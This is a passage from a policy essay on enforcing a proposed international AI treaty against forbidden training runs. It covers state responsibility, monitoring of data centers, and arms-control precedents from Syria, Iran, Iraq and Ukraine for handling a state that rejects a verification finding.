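|---|---|
| A ministry or military laboratory | Yes |
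| An official who used official powers but disobeyed orders | Yes |
| An official acting purely as a private person | No |
| A company that the state directed or controlled | Yes |
| A company or cloud customer acting alone | No, unless the state later adopts the act as its own |

State funding alone does not make a company an agent of the state. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that paying and training the rebels did not make the United States legally responsible for their unlawful acts. That would have required effective control of the operations in which the acts occurred.

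Even when a private act is not the state's own, the state may have failed in its duty of due diligence, which is to take reasonable steps to prevent the act. Trapp gives the example of a citizen who uses a chemical weapon while fighting in an insurgency abroad. The home state may have failed to ban such use, failed to enforce a ban, or been unable to enforce one outside its territory. The convention does not distinguish between these possibilities, but Trapp points out that the state's responsibility would differ if it had ordered the attack.

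A government can also become responsible for a breach through what it does afterward. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not hold Iran responsible for the initial attack. It did hold Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, and for the occupation once Iran's leaders endorsed it. By the same reasoning, a government that discovers a company's forbidden model and keeps it for its own use adopts the breach as its own. It should instead stop the training run, preserve the evidence and then have the model destroyed under supervision.

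Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report violations. A cloud provider or government that stays silent would come under suspicion, while one that reports a violation would shift suspicion to the customer or company it names. The duty would not help much at the example site, where the chips alert the verifier to a suspect job within an hour. A report made after that alert proves little, because a state that ordered the run could then blame the company. The duty would be more useful where the chips give no warning, such as at an undeclared site or in a hall where someone has altered them. Even at the example site, the provider's internal messages could show when its staff first knew about the job and whom they told.

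### A state that arranges not to know

A government could avoid blame by keeping itself ignorant of violations, for example by leaving its regulator without staff or encouraging providers to sell computing that they cannot inspect.

The International Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in the Corfu Channel case, after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and nobody could prove who had laid them. The court ruled in 1949 that Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania's control of its waters made direct evidence hard to get. That control did not in itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, and it did not shift the burden of proof. But Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and the court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. It therefore held Albania responsible for failing to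 warn the ships.

This reasoning helps against a government that monitors its data centers closely and claims to have seen nothing. It works less well against one that never monitored them, because Albania's own vigilance was part of the evidence against it. An AI treaty should therefore require governments to monitor their data centers. It could require providers to identify any customer who uses more than 6,900 chip-hours (about $21,000 at $3 per chip-hour), the level at which the draft treaty begins to require approval. Providers would also have to combine the usage of accounts with the same owner, and regulators would need the power to audit providers and stop a job.

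A full forbidden run would cost about $2.1 million in rent, which a provider could hardly overlook. But the bill shows only how much computing the customer bought, and many customers doing permitted work would spend as much. A state that made all the required checks and still missed the run should not be liable for it. If the state skipped those checks, the council could find a breach of the duty to supervise without having to prove what the government knew.

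Some governments will fail to comply because they lack trained people or suitable laws. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations due under the Chemical Weapons Convention were still missing. The OPCW generally treated such failures as gaps in implementation and offered help, but in 2013, 97 members still had not adopted all the necessary measures. An AI treaty can be stricter because far fewer countries have large data centers. It could offer the same help but require the chips to stay off until the government can supervise them.

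## Responding when a state rejects the finding

The accused government can reject the council's finding, however carefully the council rules. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this problem in his January 1961 essay "After Detection—What?" He argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government that expects to discourage, avoid or withstand the response.

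Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, sorted the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps that restore the position the injured country would have had without the treaty, and steps that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's 1961 essay at length. Iklé expected little of world opinion because "memory is so short", and he thought restoring the old position was too weak a threat. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since a cheater would keep its gains if undetected and lose only those gains if caught.

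The earlier condition for deterring a breach supports him. If there are no false alarms, the penalty has to be at least:

minimum penalty = gain × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the chance that other states detect the breach multiplied by the chance that they respond once they do. The table assumes a gain of 30.

| Chance of detection | Chance of a response after detection | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|
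| 90% | 100% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 7 |
| 90% | 50% | 37 |
| 99% | 50% | 31 |

If other states respond only half the time, the penalty has to be 11 times as large, and better sensors barely reduce it.

Iklé wrote that the evidence must "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". An elected government needs public support for an expensive response, so it has a motive to find fault with the evidence. Roberts suspects that some of America's partners find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

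Some of the allies' doubts about American evidence were reasonable. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, known as Yellow Rain, in Southeast Asia. The case relied heavily on one laboratory's results, which government laboratories in Britain and the United States could not confirm. Other scientists identified many of the yellow spots as bee droppings. Roberts says the episode convinced many allies that they couldn't trust American evidence.

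States may not respond to a violation even when they are certain of it. Germany openly renounced the military limits of the Versailles Treaty in 1935. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that Britain and France objected but did nothing more.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN-OPCW team, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. The OPCW's existing fact-finding mission could report only whether someone had used them.

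On April 4, 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and in October the joint team blamed the Syrian government. The sarin's impurities matched a precursor from Syria's former stockpile. Samples the Syrian government supplied also contained sarin.

Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town. That was a fair technical criticism, because they had to rely on samples and witnesses that other people brought out of a war zone. But Russia had vetoed an extension of the team's mandate on October 24, two days before the report came out, so the report's flaws can't have been the reason for that veto. The mandate expired after Russia vetoed two more drafts on November 16 and 17, the second of which would have extended it by only 30 days.

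The OPCW's executive council could not agree either. Trapp describes two rival drafts, neither of which the council adopted. Iran and Russia questioned the integrity of the investigations in their draft, while Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States held Syria responsible in theirs and listed steps it had to take.

The result was different in the full conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members, where no state has a veto. Trapp gives the three votes from 2018.

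| Vote | For the investigators' side | Against |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018: create an attribution team | 82 | 24 |
| November 2018: reject a Chinese-Russian draft on the OPCW's "integrity" | 82 | 30 |
| November 2018: adopt a budget that paid for the team | 99 | 27 |
| April 2021: suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 |

By 2021 the attribution team had published two reports blaming the Syrian air force. That evidence may explain the smaller opposition, though the votes were on different questions and 34 states abstained in the suspension vote.

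The most damaging dispute concerned the attack on Douma in April 2018, after which no state requested a challenge inspection. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used there. Two months later an internal paper leaked in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, concluded that the two chlorine cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would make the government less likely to be responsible. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that managers had changed an early draft to make the evidence look stronger. An OPCW inquiry concluded in February 2020 that both men had incomplete information because much of the analysis was done later.

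The attribution team then spent two years on the case. In January 2023 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. It also examined the theory that someone staged the attack and found no support for it.

Henderson's question had technical merit, because other engineers can test how a falling cylinder would damage a roof. The OPCW should have published his analysis next to the ones it preferred and explained its choice. Keeping his analysis private made an ordinary disagreement among staff look like a cover-up. Russia's position had less merit, because more than a week before inspectors reached the site, it had already announced that the attack was staged.

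Neither Russia nor Bashar al-Assad's government ever accepted the findings. Syria began to cooperate fully only after Assad fell in December 2024. This fits Roberts's observation in 2001 that few states had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

### Iran after the vote of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The main reason was Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and suspended cooperation in early July.

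The vote probably did not cause the war, although the timing made the accusation sound plausible. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. The agency's findings also didn't support a claim that Iran was about to build a bomb. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said that week that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

Part of Iran's complaint is still reasonable. A public finding can make an attack easier to justify politically, whatever the inspectors intended, and records of where a state keeps its nuclear material would help anyone choosing targets.

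The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents access.

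Iran objects on security grounds. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran refused to hold talks on monitoring under military threat. That threat is real, since attackers hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on February 28, 2026. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. Grossi answered that Iran is legally obliged to give access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Both can be right, because the attacks interrupted the inspections and Iran still has a duty to let them resume. But Iran's security argument cannot excuse its failure to explain the uranium traces in the six years before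 the attack.

An AI treaty could reduce this problem by forbidding members to use force for a fixed period after a finding, while the accused can still respond. It could also let the accused restore access gradually, starting with power readings and sealed logs before foreign inspectors enter the building. The IAEA has similarly urged Iran to take "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

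### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear program, and a UN commission called UNSCOM inspected the rest. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, and member governments lent it staff, photographs and listening equipment.

From 1996, UNSCOM intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. The units that hid them also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help anyone trying to overthrow him. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq's security forces, and that some of the eavesdropping had happened without UNSCOM's knowledge. American officials said they had helped UNSCOM in order to find hidden weapons.

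UNSCOM's inspectors withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for obstructing them, and UNSCOM never returned. Koch and colleagues judge that the bombing was counterproductive.

Iraq's complaint about spying was therefore partly true, but it doesn't explain all of its conduct. Iraq had been filing false declarations and blocking inspectors since 1991, long before the eavesdropping began. Better evidence changed the inspectors' minds. In 1995 a defector revealed the extent of the secret nuclear program, and Iraq then appeared to comply with most of its nuclear obligations.

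After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies found that it had already destroyed nearly all its banned weapons, most of them soon after the 1991 war. But Iraq had destroyed many of them without witnesses and could not prove they were gone. An operator who erases a forbidden model before inspectors arrive would have the same difficulty, which is a good reason to require supervised destruction.

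The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. This removed a conflict of interest, but the new inspectors could not enter Iraq until November 2002.

### The laboratories in Ukraine

In the fourth dispute, soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories there were working on biological weapons. In June it requested a formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention. Members had held only one before, in 1997, on Cuba's claim that an American aircraft had released crop pests. That meeting also produced no definite conclusion.

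Eighty-nine countries took part in the new meeting, held in Geneva in September 2022. Russia presented documents, which it said came from the laboratories, about collections of dangerous germs, research projects and shipments of samples. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories monitored disease under a cooperation program that was public. The meeting ended without agreement.

Russia then asked the Security Council to create a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's 15 members, including the United States. On November 2, 2022, only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained.

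The documents didn't prove that a weapons program existed, because laboratories that study disease also keep germ collections and ship samples. The convention permits such work for peaceful purposes, and Roberts calls the line between permitted and prohibited biological work "murky". A neutral inspection might have helped, but the convention has no inspectors. The United States had ended negotiations on an inspection system in 2001, so it had no impartial body to turn to when Russia accused it.

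Russia's request for an independent inquiry was reasonable in principle. But its proposed commission would have included the accuser and one of the accused, and Russia had been repeating its conclusion in public for months.

### Which safeguards persuaded anyone

Using several laboratories worked well for questions of chemistry. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the poison. The OPCW took its own samples, sent them to independent laboratories and confirmed the British result. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical. The OPCW explained that this chemical was in a control sample it had included to test the laboratory's accuracy.

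In 2019 Russia joined a consensus to add this family of nerve agents to the convention's list of controlled chemicals, while still denying that it had carried out the attack. Independent laboratories had identified the substance but could not show who had used it.

Publishing methods also will not persuade a government that decided on its answer before the tests, but it forces critics to say which step went wrong. A treaty could make this a rule by treating an objection as technical only if the accused state names the disputed step and proposes a test that could prove the objection wrong. Iran's 2003 claim about contaminated centrifuge parts and Henderson's claim about the cylinders would have qualified, but a general claim that someone staged the evidence would not. The secretariat should answer every qualifying objection in writing and attach any dissent from its own staff. Interim measures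 should continue in the meantime.

Separating fact-finding from blame helps inspectors get access. Syria let in the fact-finding mission, which could not assign blame. According to Trapp, unity at the OPCW broke down after the Security Council created a joint team that could. But the separation did not protect the fact-finders once others had used their work to accuse someone. In their draft, Iran and Russia questioned the fact-finding mission as well as the joint team, and Iran blamed the IAEA for a decision that belonged to the governments on its Board.

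The accused's main allies rarely changed sides in these disputes, so their importance depended on the voting rules. Russia could end the joint team in New York with a single veto, but 24 votes against were not enough to stop its successor in The Hague. A credible finding is more likely to influence undecided states, such as the 11 that abstained on Iran in 2025, the 34 that abstained on Syria in 2021 and the ten that abstained on the Ukrainian laboratories.

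### Why a chip verdict is harder to defend

Outsiders may not be able to see the evidence behind a chip verdict. Inspectors can divide a soil sample among several countries, but no state will share its model that way. Cryptographic methods such as the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier could help. An article in Lawfare describes this approach as a big advance on letting people look at secret equipment. Such a proof may satisfy the verifier's cryptographers, but officials in other countries would still have to trust those cryptographers.

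The dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how long it can take to persuade allies with secret evidence. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, but withheld many details to protect its sources. According to Koch and colleagues, Russia would not acknowledge that the missile existed. The United States publicly named the missile in late 2017. NATO's members jointly declared Russia in violation in December 2018, after more than four years of briefings, and the United States left the treaty the following August. A government accusing a rival of a two-week training run could not wait that long for its allies to agree.

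To speed up the response to a rejection, the secretariat could prepare a full version and a public summary of each finding. The summary would list the tests, their measured error rates, the results and the hashes of the sealed records. A small group of experts from undecided states, chosen before any dispute, could examine the full version at the site and say publicly whether it supports the summary.

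Finding those experts may be difficult. The OPCW can rely on networks of designated laboratories, which it regularly tests for proficiency. Far fewer people understand leading AI chips, and many of them work for companies in the United States or China, or depend on those companies for equipment. An AI treaty would have to fund laboratories in other countries and require regular proficiency tests using chips with known faults.

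Investing in more neutral laboratories could make the panel's verdicts much more reliable. Suppose a neutral laboratory reaches the wrong answer 5% of the time, while each rival's laboratory always supports its own government. If the panel consists of the two rivals' laboratories and one neutral laboratory, the neutral laboratory casts the deciding vote, so the panel is wrong 5% of the time. If the panel has three neutral laboratories and decides by a simple majority of the five, it is wrong only 0.7% of the time, as long as the neutral laboratories' errors are independent.

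Even a persuasive finding might not change the behavior of the United States or China. Each can veto Security Council action, and neither is likely to give in to threats that might work against a smaller country. Koch and colleagues studied four arms control disputes and offer some hope. The only one that ended in success, over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, was also the only purely bilateral one. They think that if America's allies had been parties to the treaty, the allies would not have kept up the pressure for six years. One case is weak evidence, however, especially since Koch and colleagues accept that the Soviet Union might have held out longer without Gorbachev.

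Iklé's remedy also has a serious drawback for AI. A state can respond to a broken missile limit by building more missiles, but if one side breaks a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, resuming the race would bring closer the danger that led both sides to sign, so the threat to do it would be hard to believe. Better responses, such as cutting off chip exports, ending access to shared computing or requiring inspectors at more sites, would hurt the violator without adding to the danger. Members should agree on a list of these steps in advance and be able to take them without the accused state's consent.

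### National verification alongside the common body

If neither the United States nor China will accept an unwelcome ruling, each will want to check the other for itself. Panda and McKeon distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often confuse. The IAEA checks states' civilian programs as an outside agency, whereas the parties to arms control treaties judge each other. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the two by creating a common technical body and explicitly supporting independent checks by both countries.

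The best argument for national checks is that governments will make them anyway. A president deciding whether to resume a suspended AI program will trust American experts more than an international panel, and China's leaders will likewise trust Chinese experts more. National checks would continue if a veto stopped the common body from acting, and they could reveal that a rival had infiltrated the secretariat. They can also clear an accused state, as American intelligence cleared the Soviet Union over its silos in the 1970s.

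But national checks can weaken the common body. A government with its own conclusion has less reason to accept the panel's. It may also use the inspectors to collect intelligence, as happened in Iraq. States without strong intelligence services would have to choose which rival to believe. A government may also keep quiet about a violation it has found. American leaders did this in some nuclear cases, when they thought the program was irreversible and publicity would encourage other states to cheat.

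As with the repeated tests discussed earlier, agreement between the two kinds of check also proves little if both depend on the same firmware.

On balance, an AI treaty should allow national verification, because a ban would be unenforceable, but should keep it separate from the inspections. Governments could give the secretariat intelligence as leads, but inspectors would share with them only the findings available to every party. Unlike UNSCOM, the treaty organization should employ its inspectors directly and ban any equipment that the host has not examined.

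Both governments should also receive the same raw verdicts and file their technical analyses within a fixed time, perhaps ten days. Suppose the American team concludes that the silent hall hid a training run and the Chinese team blames a faulty update. The secretariat could compare the two analyses step by step and might find that the teams agree about the power readings and disagree only about whether the update can produce false reports. The neutral laboratories would then need to test only the update. If the governments still disagreed after the tests, extra monitoring of the hall could continue while they argued.
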